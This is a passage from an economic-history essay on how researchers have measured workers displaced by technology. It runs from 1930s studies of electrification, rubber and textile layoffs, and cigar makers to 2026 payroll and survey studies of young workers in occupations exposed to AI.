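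A simple comparison of electricity prices and jobs could mislead. If business weakens in a state, factories there may use less power, which lowers its price, while builders order less concrete. Cheap electricity would then seem to cause job losses that were due to weak business. Morin therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that changed the price of electricity without otherwise affecting concrete plants.

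He found one in how each state generated its power. Hydroelectric plants already captured about 90 per cent of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal-fired plants captured about 25 per cent of the energy in coal, and higher steam pressures and better boilers were raising that share quickly. Electricity prices therefore tended to fall faster in states that had relied on coal in 1927. Morin used that reliance to predict each state's fall in price between 1927 and 1937, and compared the predicted falls with what happened at the state's concrete plants.

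Concrete suited Morin's study because it is heavy and some of it hardens within hours, so plants have to be near their customers and cannot move to wherever power is cheap. Morin digitised the census returns of individual plants and matched 630 that appeared in both 1929 and 1935. These plants averaged about 13 workers.

Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more electric horsepower per worker, produced more concrete per worker and charged less for it. When the price of electricity fell one percentage point a year faster, employment fell about 2.5 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Morin found no statistically significant effect on output. He concluded that plants used the machinery to cut jobs because customers did not buy enough extra concrete to keep the workers employed.

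His finding of "no significant effect" on output is inconclusive. His best estimates are that output rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points for each point the electricity price fell, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could have been a fall or a much larger rise.

The fall in concrete prices is also puzzlingly large, at 2.5 to 3 per cent for each 1 per cent off the price of electricity. Electricity cost these plants only about 2 per cent of their revenue, and wages less than half of it. Cutting the workforce by 3 per cent would have saved less than 1.5 per cent of revenue, so the plants seem to have reduced prices by more than they saved. A deeper slump in the coal states could explain the lower prices and fewer jobs even if electric mixers played no part. But a deeper slump should also have reduced output, and Morin's best estimates are that output rose as electricity became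 cheaper. He got similar results when he allowed for farming and for the housing boom of the 1920s. Leaving out plants near new dams made little difference to the estimated effect on jobs, though the instrument then predicted electricity prices less reliably.

Morin also writes that cheaper electricity explains 15 per cent of the fall in employment. This figure appears to describe how strongly the two are related, not what share of the jobs disappeared because of electricity. His tables show that when the fall in electricity prices was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much plants or states differ, the fall in employment was larger by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The figure therefore probably doesn't provide what people in the 1930s wanted, a division of lost jobs between machines and the Depression.

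Electricity prices fell by an average of roughly 2 per cent a year, so his estimate would imply that cheaper electricity reduced employment by 5 or 6 per cent a year. Employment at these plants actually fell by about 4 per cent a year. Cheaper electricity would then account for more than the entire loss, which is not believable because construction had also collapsed. The study is better evidence that electrification reduced jobs at some plants than of how many it eliminated.

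The effect on employment was clearest in counties where farm output had fallen most, which Morin takes as a sign of a deeper slump. He suggests that plants used the bad years to re-equip and dismiss workers. This fits Slichter's point that weak sales push employers towards labour-saving machinery, and is another reason the effects of machines are so hard to separate from those of the Depression.

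*Powering Up Productivity*, a study of electrification across American manufacturing, found that output and employment both rose in places and industries where firms had been small, while productivity rose without job growth where firms had been large. Concrete plants were small, yet they seem to have cut jobs, perhaps because few customers were building in the early 1930s. Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, left open whether his result applies to the whole economy. Buyers who pay less for concrete can spend the savings elsewhere, and any jobs this creates would be outside concrete plants.

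### What comparison adds, and what it costs

Jerome and the National Research Project could describe how a plant had changed, but to calculate what would have happened otherwise, they had to assume that the old method would have continued and that sales would have been the same. Feigenbaum and Gross could observe cities that still used the old method in the same year, during the same national slump. They could also count people who had never worked for a telephone company, which they could not have done by visiting exchanges.

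Haustein (2025), in *Melting Opportunities*, applied a similar idea to the household refrigerator, which ruined the ice trade. People in prosperous regions may have bought more refrigerators and had more chances to change jobs, so Haustein compared ice sellers with workers in other industries as well as comparing regions. The refrigerator raised the chance of leaving the ice trade by about 11 percentage points on average. Haustein also checked that the Depression had not hit ice sellers harder than other workers, which would have produced the same pattern.

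The 1930s investigators could have made a rough version of the telephone comparison from newspaper reports of the conversions and census counts of operators. Tracing individual women required computers, family trees and named census records that became public only after 72 years, too late for a government deciding in 1935 whether to retrain operators.

The later studies also depend on unusually simple cases. Dial equipment did one task, arrived on a known date and served one city. A telephone exchange in Lawrence could not take local calls away from Lowell, so the unconverted city was a fair comparison. Concrete plants also sold mostly to nearby customers. Kaplan's coal mines, by contrast, competed with one another, so machinery at one could eliminate jobs at another.

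### Clague's objections

Clague complained that special surveys quickly go out of date, because productivity keeps changing and a survey describes only one moment. He also complained that they are hard to repeat or link to later surveys. The Bureau's great study of hand and machine labour in the 1890s had become, he wrote, "wholly useless except as a historical document". He made an exception for studies like the Bureau's work on blast furnaces, which measured the rate of change over many years, so later researchers could build on them.

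A survey of one industry also misses what happens in others. Clague noted that growth in electrical manufacturing partly offset jobs lost to new techniques in glassmaking, and he could not see how to combine the two industries in one measure of productivity.

Clague's point that a rival firm without new equipment may be the one that closes is especially relevant to studies of a single plant. In sheet steel, the losses such a study could miss were potentially large. Givens reported that one of the continuous mills introduced in 1927 could produce as much as 40 or 50 old-style mills, and that full adoption would displace 10,000 men. An investigator at a new mill might have seen only new jobs, because the losses would have come at dozens of old mills, perhaps in other states. Similarly, a survey of refrigerator factories would have missed any ice sellers who lost work to refrigerators.

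Clague sketched a study that might overcome this. It would take one or two industries, start with the arrival of a machine, follow its effects through every plant and into related industries, and then trace a sample of the people who lost their jobs. He thought the glass industry of six or seven years earlier would have been ideal. He warned that such a study would take an enormous amount of time and money, and advised against attempting it on a small scale.

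### Call centres

Call centres are the nearest modern equivalent of the telephone exchange, and Clague's objections apply to them too. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the share of working women whose jobs the dial threatened was similar to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service workers.

A call centre that is growing may be taking work from centres elsewhere. For example, an American bank might close a call centre with 1,000 employees and send the work to Manila, where 700 people handle it with the help of AI. An investigator in Manila would find 700 new jobs at a centre that uses AI, while one in America would find 1,000 lost jobs and might blame outsourcing. They would find the net loss of 300 jobs only by combining their counts.

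A worldwide total would avoid this problem, because moving a job from one country to another leaves the total unchanged. Relocation alone would not easily explain a fall in that total, unless the new centres needed fewer people for the same work. The fall could still have causes other than AI, such as companies having fewer customers or moving routine enquiries to ordinary websites and apps.

The total could also understate how much the work had changed, as the number of telephone operators did in the 1920s. Suppose that call centres worldwide employ 95 people for every 100 they employed three years earlier. If customers make 10 per cent more enquiries, the old methods would need 110 people, so the constructive displacement is 15, three times the fall in employment. If enquiries have dropped by 5 per cent, the old methods would also need 95 people, so none of the fall can be attributed to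 AI. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of enquiries as well as employment figures.

Clague's worry about dates is more pressing now, because a careful study of a call centre that installed a chatbot in early 2024 would describe software that companies have since replaced several times. A monthly series of employment figures would link one study to the next, but it would not record what the software at each centre could do.

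An investigator who traced the workers would also need a comparison group. Feigenbaum and Gross compared the telephone operators with similar women in unconverted cities. If most people who left call centres moved to lower-paid jobs, that would resemble the operators' experience, but people left call centres long before chatbots arrived, and some of them probably took pay cuts too. To attribute the lower pay to AI, the investigator would have to know whether leavers now do worse than leavers did in, say, 2019, and whether the same has happened to people leaving other office jobs.

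Comparing call centres by the date they adopted AI would be harder than comparing cities by the date they switched to dial telephones. A chatbot may start with password resets and take over other enquiries gradually, so the changeover has no single date. Centres also compete across borders, though language might limit this, since a centre in Manila cannot easily take calls in Finnish. If chatbots became good at some languages well before others, researchers could compare centres by the languages they serve. They would still need to know when each centre began using AI, how many enquiries it handled and how many people it employed.

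## Following displaced workers

An employment total for an industry doesn't show what happened to the people who left it. A displaced weaver may have found a better job within a week, or may still be looking two years later. Researchers began tracing displaced workers in the 1920s, and the National Research Project later did so on a much larger scale.

### Three early studies

Lubin (1929), in *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry*, studied laid-off workers from many industries, whereas Myers studied only clothing cutters. Clague and Couper studied the entire workforces of two rubber factories, in New Haven and Hartford, and also collected information on the workers' families. Jerome compared the three groups' earnings in their new jobs.

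| Study | Workers | Place | Jobs lost | Earned at least as much in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubin | About 750 | Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago | About 1928 | 46 per cent |
| Myers | Over 500 | Chicago | 1922–26 | About 54 per cent |
| Clague and Couper | About 1,200 | New Haven and Hartford | 1929 | A smaller share, especially of women |

The cutters, the most skilled of the three groups, did best, although Jerome thought that more skilled workers would have more trouble after being displaced because they had more to lose. One likely reason for the cutters' success is that most of them looked for work when business was good, whereas many of the rubber workers must still have been looking when the Depression began. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the business cycle more than the trades.

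Dismissal pay also makes the comparison harder. Some of the cutters received it, and so did the long-serving rubber workers. A person with money in hand can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one, which would raise pay in the next job but lengthen the time out of work.

The pay figures also leave out workers who had not found a job. Suppose 100 people each earned $30 a week before a layoff. Fifty find new jobs at $30, and the other fifty find no work. A researcher who asks only about pay in the new job will report that nobody took a cut, although the group's total earnings have halved.

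The fullest account of Lubin's results on time out of work is the American Federation of Labor's summary in *Unemployment in the United States*. Of the workers who found jobs, only 11.5 per cent did so in less than a month. More than 60 per cent were out of work for over three months, and 32 per cent for six months or longer. Only 31 per cent of the workers could find even temporary work in the meantime.

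Fewer than a tenth of the workers got their old jobs back, and only a third of those who found work stayed in the same industry. Some clothing cutters became petrol station attendants, and a machinist sold hosiery for a mail-order firm. According to the federation, 48 per cent of the men who found work took lower pay. That roughly agrees with Jerome's figure of 46 per cent who earned at least as much as before, though the two figures leave about 6 per cent unaccounted for.

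The federation was arguing for shorter hours and a national employment service, so it had reason to emphasize hardship. It was also careless with percentages. It reported that 35 people, or 5 per cent, had been out of work for a year. But 35 is 5 per cent of 700, close to Lubin's whole sample, so the figure probably includes people who were still looking for work.

These workers had looked for work in fairly good times. Industrial output reached a record in June 1929, although unemployment among union members was 9 per cent that month, according to the federation's figures in *Unemployment in the United States*. Lubin's results are therefore fairly strong evidence that finding a new job could take months even without a depression.

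The three studies are weaker evidence of how much harm the machines did, because none appears to have had a comparison group. Few of Lubin's men over 45 found work, for example, but older men had trouble finding work anyway. Jerome cited a survey of New Haven in which the share of men idle for lack of work rose steadily with age from the late thirties onwards. To isolate the effect of displacement, Lubin would have had to compare his older men with others of the same age who had left their jobs for different reasons.

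The results also depend on which workers lose their jobs. Jerome reported a suggestion that employers cutting staff dismissed their least efficient workers. If so, a study of partial layoffs will find people who would have struggled in any job search. Clague and Couper avoided this problem by studying factory closures, in which the best workers lost their jobs along with the worst. But a closure also puts hundreds of people with the same skills on one local labour market at once, which makes it harder for all of them to find work.

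### How many are out of work at once

The force of Clague's reply to the claim that displacement is only temporary depends on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Measured in months, the number out of work at any moment is

people displaced each month × average months out of work.

In the memorandum that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published, Clague used six months as a hypothetical average time out of work. Lubin's results suggest that the figure was reasonable. If the people in each of Lubin's groups were out of work for about the middle of the range (two months for those who took one to three, for instance), the average comes to about five months. The true average was probably longer, because people who were still looking for work would be unemployed for longer than Lubin recorded.

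The average can hide very different experiences. Imagine that factories displace 1,000 people a month, half of whom find work after one month and half after nine. The average is again five months, so 5,000 people are out of work at any time. But 4,500 of them belong to the slower half:

500 × 1 + 500 × 9 = 500 + 4,500 = 5,000.

An economist who follows laid-off workers will find that half are back at work within a month, but in the same labour market, nine in ten of the people at an employment office will belong to the group that takes nine months to find work. This difference may be one reason why optimists and pessimists about machines could each point to evidence.

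The formula also can't separate the effect of machines from that of the Depression. If a slump lengthens the average search from five months to fifteen, the number of unemployed rises from 5,000 to 15,000, even though factories displace no more people than before. Both the machines and the slump are necessary for this increase, as at the stove factory, so the formula can't divide the extra 10,000 between them.

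The number of displaced workers who remain unemployed also does not equal the rise in total unemployment. When a displaced cutter takes a job at a petrol station, someone else who wanted that job may stay unemployed. A study that follows only the cutters no longer counts the cutter as unemployed and does not include the other person. Feigenbaum and Gross partly overcame this problem in their work on telephone operators by also counting employment among all young women in each city.

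### Workers whom researchers could not find

Clague and Couper's investigators found 92 per cent of the workers in New Haven but only about half of those in Hartford. Clague thought the missing workers posed no difficulty in New Haven but put many of the basic results from Hartford in doubt, because the missing workers might have fared very differently from those who were found.

Suppose that in each city, 60 per cent of the people the investigators found had new jobs.

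| City | Found | Share with jobs if none of the missing had one | Share with jobs if all of the missing had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven | 92 per cent | 55 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Hartford | 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 80 per cent |

In New Haven, more than half of the workers must have had jobs, even if none of the missing 8 per cent did. In Hartford, the investigators could not have determined whether most workers had found jobs. Interviewing more people would have helped only if they were among the missing.

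It is hard to guess which way the error goes, because people who left town may have gone to a good job elsewhere or lost their homes. Feigenbaum and Gross missed an even larger share of the telephone operators, but they could at least use the census to adjust for traits such as age.

Clague listed other weaknesses of such studies. They took so much time and money that researchers could do only a few, and clear cases of technological unemployment were hard to find because most layoffs had several causes. Researchers might also choose the strangest cases because they were the most interesting. He wanted universities and city groups to do many small local studies, which would have made it easier to tell unusual cases from typical ones.

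### The National Research Project's work histories

The Project's 20,000 work histories came from places with very different industries. Kaplan described the plan in his paper for the Works Progress Administration. In Scotts Run, West Virginia, the staff interviewed coal miners while the mines were still installing loading machines. In Millville, New Jersey, a glass factory had mechanised, and a textile mill had hired some of the factory's former workers. Interviewers asked each person about past jobs and periods of unemployment to see how often people changed employer, industry or occupation.

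The railway records covered everyone who had worked for thirteen large railways during three payroll periods, in 1924, 1929 and 1933. For each of about 400,000 people, they listed age, year of entry, each occupation, and the date and reason for every break in service. With such records, researchers don't have to rely on workers' memories or lose track of people who change address. But the records stopped when a worker left the railway, so the staff also interviewed a sample of the workers about what they had done during the breaks or after leaving.

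Kaplan wanted similar records for other industries, but copying them would have been too burdensome for the companies and too expensive for the Project. Apart from the railways, only the Amoskeag textile mills in Manchester, New Hampshire, could supply extensive personnel files.

In some small towns that depended on one industry, the staff interviewed a sample of all residents. In Brazil, Indiana, where the main industry made bricks and other clay products, the WPA (1940) found that more than a third of the people able to work were unemployed in 1936. Employment in the clay plants had dropped from 1,565 in 1929 to 162 in 1933 and recovered only to 282 by 1935. A survey of the whole town includes young people the plants never hired, whom a study of dismissed workers would miss. However, it can't show how many people were jobless because of machinery, and a 90% drop in four years, followed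 by a partial recovery, looks mainly like an effect of the slump.

### Manchester's cigar makers

One of the clearest cases of replacement by machine was in Manchester, where a cigar factory mechanised in 1931 and some 200 young women replaced more than 600 men who had made cigars by hand. The Project's first report on labour markets, *Cigar makers, after the lay-off* (Creamer and Swackhamer, 1937), was about these men.

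More than 600 people lost their jobs at the factory, but its employment fell by only about 400 because it also hired 200 new workers. An investigator who had only the totals would have missed a third of the displaced men. In the language of the period, the factory had "absorbed" 200 workers, though none of them were people it had displaced.

Even here, the machines may not explain the whole loss. Jerome's staff had visited two factories that needed only 60 per cent as much labour after installing cigar machines. At that rate, 200 machine operators would do the work of about 333 hand workers, not 600. Either the Manchester machines saved much more labour than those Jerome's staff saw, or the factory was also making fewer cigars, which would not be surprising in 1931.

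### The closing of the Amoskeag mills

The Amoskeag company, which claimed to be the largest textile company in the world, stopped production in September 1935. It had employed as many as 11,000 people in a single week that year, in a city of about 75,000. For *Labor and the Shut-Down of the Amoskeag Textile Mills*, Creamer and Coulter (1939) drew 1,534 names from the personnel files of people who had left in 1935. Interviewers reached 1,114 of them 13 to 22 months after they had lost their jobs and obtained 1,068 usable histories.

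Only 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women had found any private work since leaving the mills. The study's figures show that some of them had lost that work by 15 October 1936.

| Group | Interviewed | In private work | Looking for work | Not looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single men | 173 | 61 (35%) | 112 | 0 |
| Married men | 376 | 115 (31%) | 251 | 10 |
| Single women | 167 | 36 (22%) | 122 | 9 |
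| Married women | 352 | 34 (10%) | 238 | 80 |

Creamer and Coulter found that married men did better than single men in every age group. Single men appear to have done slightly better overall, but only because they were younger, and younger men found work more easily. Creamer and Coulter suggested that married men were more willing to take a poor job because they had families to support, and that employers often favoured them for the same reason.

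Nearly a quarter of the married women were neither working nor looking for a job. A modern unemployment rate would leave them out, even those who had stopped looking because there was no work.

A quarter of the men who found jobs, or a tenth of all the men interviewed, did so within a month. Nine in ten of the people still looking in October 1936 had been unemployed ever since they left the mills. Averaging the search times of those who had found work would therefore have greatly understated how long it took to find a job, and nobody could yet know how long the others would take.

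The interviewers failed to find 369 people, almost a quarter of the sample. Among those whose histories were usable, 23 per cent had private jobs in October 1936. The true share could have been anywhere from 17 per cent, if none of the missing 369 had one, to 43 per cent, if all did. Creamer and Coulter believed that most of the missing people had left Manchester and that some had probably found work, so the share was probably above 23 per cent. But even at 43 per cent, most of the workers had no private job more than a year after the mills closed.

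Many of them had spent part of that time waiting for the mills to reopen, and there was some reason to hope for this until the court ordered the company's liquidation in July 1936. When a company official visited the workers' tenements in the winter after the closure, about 80 per cent of those he interviewed asked when the mills would reopen. In a ballot, 54 per cent of 6,802 workers said they would accept changes in wages and conditions if it meant steady work. People therefore had good reason not to look very hard elsewhere during some of their measured time out of work.

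Work was scarce. Between April 1935 and October 1936 the state employment office placed only 544 people in private jobs. Nearly 45 per cent of the jobs that former Amoskeag workers found were outside Manchester, including almost all of the textile jobs. Later interviews might have given a more favorable picture, because new companies in the old mill buildings employed more than 3,000 people by July 1937. But Pacific Mills, one of the largest tenants, soon withdrew, and in 1938 almost 29 per cent of the city's families were again living on public aid or relief work.

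Whether these workers were technologically unemployed depends on the definition. Cotton manufacturing had been moving to the southern states, where labour was cheaper and new mills were installing automatic looms. Much of Amoskeag's equipment was old, and its owners had withdrawn a large cash reserve from the business. Clague would have counted the workers, since his definition covered industries that moved to another region. Anyone counting only jobs lost to machinery would have had to estimate how much of the southern mills' advantage came from looms rather than low wages.

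The study is therefore best read as evidence of what happens when a city's largest employer closes during a depression. A lone bookkeeper who loses her job to software in a growing city is in a much better position than one of 11,000 textile workers in Manchester. But the comparison would be much closer if software displaced most of a city's office workers within a year.

### Surveys and wage records today

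The nearest modern equivalent of these interviews is the Displaced Worker Supplement, questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds to the monthly household survey, usually every two years. Interviewers ask adults whether they lost a job in the previous three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. They also ask displaced workers about their old and new pay.

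The supplement largely avoids Hartford's problem. Its interviewers question a sample of the whole population about the past rather than trying to trace a list of dismissed workers, so a clerk who has moved from Ohio to Texas can turn up in the Texas part of the sample. The survey still misses people who refuse to answer, and it relies on memory. Creamer and Coulter could check their workers' memories against the company's records, but the Bureau's interviewers have no such records.

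The supplement has no category for jobs lost to technology. The 20 people the stove factory dismissed in the slump would probably answer that there was too little work. Someone replaced by software might say that the employer had abolished the position, but so would someone whose department had merged. The sample is also small. If AI displaced 25,000 people in one occupation, the survey would include about seven of them.

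Anyone can download the anonymous answers, but the delay is long. A person who loses a job in February 2026 will normally not be asked about it until early 2028. The results will come out some months later, when the software involved may be two years out of date.

Unemployment insurance records are much larger. Most employers must report each employee's earnings to the state every quarter, so a state can see when a worker's pay from one company stops, when pay from another begins, and how the two compare. The state can also follow the same people for many years, which would have solved the problem of unfinished job searches in Manchester. Because the records cover nearly everyone on an ordinary payroll, researchers can compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, which Lubin could not do.

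State wage records leave out details that Lubin's interviewers could ask about. Most states don't collect occupations or hours, so a claims clerk and a nurse at the same insurance company look alike apart from their pay. A fall in earnings may reflect a lower wage or a shorter week. When someone's pay disappears from a state's records, the person may be unemployed, retired, ill, self-employed or working in another state.

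In Manchester's case, workers who moved between states would have left a serious gap in the records. More than a fifth of the jobs former Amoskeag workers found were in other New England states, chiefly Massachusetts. A researcher with only New Hampshire's records would have counted the people in those jobs as having no earnings. To follow them, the researcher would need permission from both states, each with its own confidentiality rules. States usually have the records within months of the quarter they cover, so negotiating access can take longer than collecting the data.

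The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme links many states' wage records to data on employers and workers. Researchers can use the linked files to follow people across state lines and see their age, sex and industry, but the files generally lack a current occupation. The Bureau publishes summary tables, but researchers who want to trace a particular group need project approval, which can take many months, and must follow strict rules to protect people's identities. The files also arrive later than the states' own records.

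Neither kind of wage record shows why a job ended. For the hypothetical insurance company that laid off 200 people, the records could show what all 200 earned afterwards, but not which 80 the software had replaced. The researcher would have to get that information from the insurer.

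## Comparing workers more and less exposed to AI

Wage records can show when a person's pay stopped, but not when an employer decided against hiring someone. Most current research therefore counts the people working in each occupation instead of tracing individuals. Researchers compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, starting before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If nothing else affects employment in the two groups differently, the gap that opens between them is the effect of AI.

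Nobody could have made this kind of comparison in the 1930s, because the census recorded occupations only once every ten years and the monthly factory reports counted workers without recording their jobs or ages.

Several studies from the second half of 2026 found that employers were hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI. There is much less evidence that experienced workers are losing their jobs, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

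### The calculation

Let E be the number of people employed in occupation o in month t. A simple version of the estimating equation is

log Eₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + β(Xₒ × Aₜ) + εₒₜ

X is 1 for an exposed occupation and 0 for any other. A is 1 after AI began to spread and 0 before. The term α accounts for some occupations always being larger than others, and λ for anything that changes employment in every occupation by the same percentage in a given month, such as a general slump. The term ε is chance variation, and β is the extra change in exposed occupations after AI began to spread. Feigenbaum and Gross used the same kind of subtraction to compare cities with and without dial telephones.

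The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who last revised it in August. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three. The results below are for workers aged 22 to 25, with employment in November 2022 set at 100.

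| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 100 | 89 |
| Less exposed | 100 | 110 |

In logarithms, the difference between the two changes is

β = log(0.89) − log(1.10) = −0.117 − 0.095 = −0.212,

which means that employment is at 81 per cent of the level it would have reached by keeping pace. The shortfall is 19 per cent.

Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A gap between occupations doesn't measure how many people are out of work, because the two groups share a labour market. Suppose each group began with 100 young people, and 11 who would have become programmers became electricians instead. The more exposed group would then have 89 people and the less exposed group 111, or about 20 per cent fewer in the more exposed group, although everyone still had a job.

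### Millions of payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They measured exposure to AI mainly with the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations kept pace with experienced workers elsewhere. Only young workers fell behind, and their shortfall has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. Employers adjusted by hiring fewer people and changed base pay little.

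Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where Claude users tend to hand over whole tasks. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude. This considerably strengthens the case that AI caused the decline, since it is hard to see why another factor, such as higher interest rates, would reduce employment mainly in the first group.

However, the sample is not representative of the American economy. It has few firms with under ten employees and too many people in exposed occupations. It also includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than others. Job titles were missing for about 30 per cent of workers, so the economists filled in many from the same person's records in other months. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as facts about employment,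 not estimates of what AI caused.

Anthropic found a barely significant fall in young people's hiring, which points to the same conclusion. Its researchers also make a good case for patience by noting that economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots eliminated and how many Americans lost work to Chinese imports, though they have had far longer to study both.

### New graduates

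When people are sorted by occupation, someone who trained as a programmer but never found a programming job isn't counted as exposed to AI. Payroll records either omit that person or list them under another job, such as waiter or shop assistant.

Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren dealt with this by sorting graduates according to what they had studied. Their paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), came out as a Census Bureau working paper in September. Orr and colleagues recorded which occupations recent graduates in each subject had entered before AI spread, and averaged the exposure of those occupations:

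exposure of a subject = sum of (share of graduates entering each occupation × exposure of that occupation).

A subject has an AI exposure score of 0.6 if 60 per cent of its graduates used to become programmers, with an exposure of 0.8, and 40 per cent became teachers, with an exposure of 0.3. A graduate keeps that score whatever she ends up doing. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

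*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly household survey to study unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. It finds no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

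Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two results can be reconciled. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a café has lost income but is not unemployed. The household survey could also miss a modest rise in unemployment in such a small group. But if AI had kept most graduates from finding any work, Fairlie and Wu would very probably have seen it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years, but remains lower than it was for those who graduated soon after the 2008 recession.

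### Why hiring falls before layoffs begin

A firm's employment changes by the number of people it hires minus the number who leave. In a department with 100 junior staff, 30 might leave or be promoted each year, and the manager would normally hire 30 replacements. If AI reduces the number of juniors needed to 90, she can hire 20 that year and dismiss nobody.

Hiring has fallen by a third, although the number of jobs has fallen by only a tenth. The following year 27 juniors leave and the manager hires 27. So a fall in hiring is an early sign of displacement but exaggerates its size, and part of the fall reverses once the department has shrunk. The manager also has good reasons to avoid layoffs, because they cost money and damage goodwill, and she may want the staff back if the software disappoints.

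Slower hiring reduces employment most among young people, even when employers treat every age alike, because a larger share of young workers are recent hires. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers in their early twenties joined their employer in the past year, compared with 10 of every 100 in their forties. If hiring falls by a quarter at all ages, after a year the younger group will have ten fewer workers than it otherwise would, and the older group only two or three fewer. So a fall in young workers' employment relative to older workers' does not, by itself, show that employers have started to favor older workers.

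According to The Economist, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet of Google found that advertisements for senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen as sharply as those for junior ones. This seems to contradict the Stanford economists' payroll findings, but both can be true if advertisements reflect hiring while payrolls cover everyone already employed.

French data show that hiring can fall with little change in the total number of jobs. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer permanent contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people overall as other firms did. Using a new indicator, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) also reports that fewer people are starting careers in exposed occupations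 while overall employment is stable.

### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else affected the two groups differently after 2022. That assumption is unusually weak for this period because the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates sharply in March 2022 and technology companies were ending a hiring boom.

If interest rates caused the gap, it should be widest in the occupations that suffer most when borrowing becomes expensive. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford economists found that exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind whether interest-rate sensitivity was high or low, and the gap kept widening long after rates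 had peaked. But the sensitivity data cover broad occupations and combine all ages, so they cannot rule out that junior office jobs are unusually sensitive. Even so, interest rates seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom is a harder explanation to dismiss. A company that hired too many programmers in 2021 would hire fewer in 2023 with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and all computer occupations. They also found that by November 2022 exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others. These workers later fell below that position, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the whole decline.

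A change in tax law might also explain the gap. From 2022 American firms had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive in the short run. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. If the tax rule had caused the gap, the gap should have begun to close after that, but it grew by another four points in eleven months. This is not conclusive on its own, because firms may be slow to respond to a tax cut. But the rule mattered most for computer occupations, and the gap remains when those are left out. The American rule also can't explain why hiring of young people fell in France.

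The most damaging objection is that the decline began before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have started it. Iscenko and Curto Millet found this pattern in advertisements for exposed jobs, and The Economist reports that Morgan Frank and colleagues found it in exposed workers' prospects more generally. The Stanford economists accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were on somewhat different paths before 2022, particularly around the pandemic, so their case has to rest on what happened later.

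To control for each firm's own shocks, the economists replace the single term for each month, λₜ, with one for each firm in each month. The equation then compares exposed and less exposed workers at the same employer, so a bank that cuts all its staff by a tenth no longer contributes to the estimate. With these controls, the relative fall for young workers was 13 per cent in July 2025 and 16 per cent in September 2025. But it became noticeable only in 2024, and the economists concluded that the earlier falls were probably due at least partly to something other than AI.

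A start in 2024 fits AI as the cause better than one in late 2022, when few companies had begun to use ChatGPT. In August the economists improved the way they match jobs to exposure scores. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, acknowledges, however, that the estimates with firm-level controls now depend more on the exact specification, though they still point in the same direction. The headline figure of 19 per cent includes no such controls, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 16 per cent.

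Firm controls may also remove part of AI's effect. If a small agency adopts AI and stops hiring altogether, the control absorbs the whole change as a shock to the firm.

The gap between more and less exposed workers shrinks when the economists control for how much schooling an occupation requires. This may be because the market for graduates weakened generally, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, in which case controlling for education hides part of its effect. The regression results are consistent with both explanations.

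Remote work could also account for some of the apparent effect of AI. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and a firm whose experienced staff are at home may be reluctant to train a beginner. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI became considerably weaker in some settings after they allowed for remote work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes hiring regressions in which the AI effect was often indistinguishable from zero once remote work was included, while the remote-work effect remained. Fairlie and Wu also found some relation between graduate unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

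Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own data and still found a divergence between more and less exposed workers. AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that small differences in sample and method can determine which one appears to explain the divergence. I don't expect more regressions on the same occupations to settle the question.

### Firms that adopted AI

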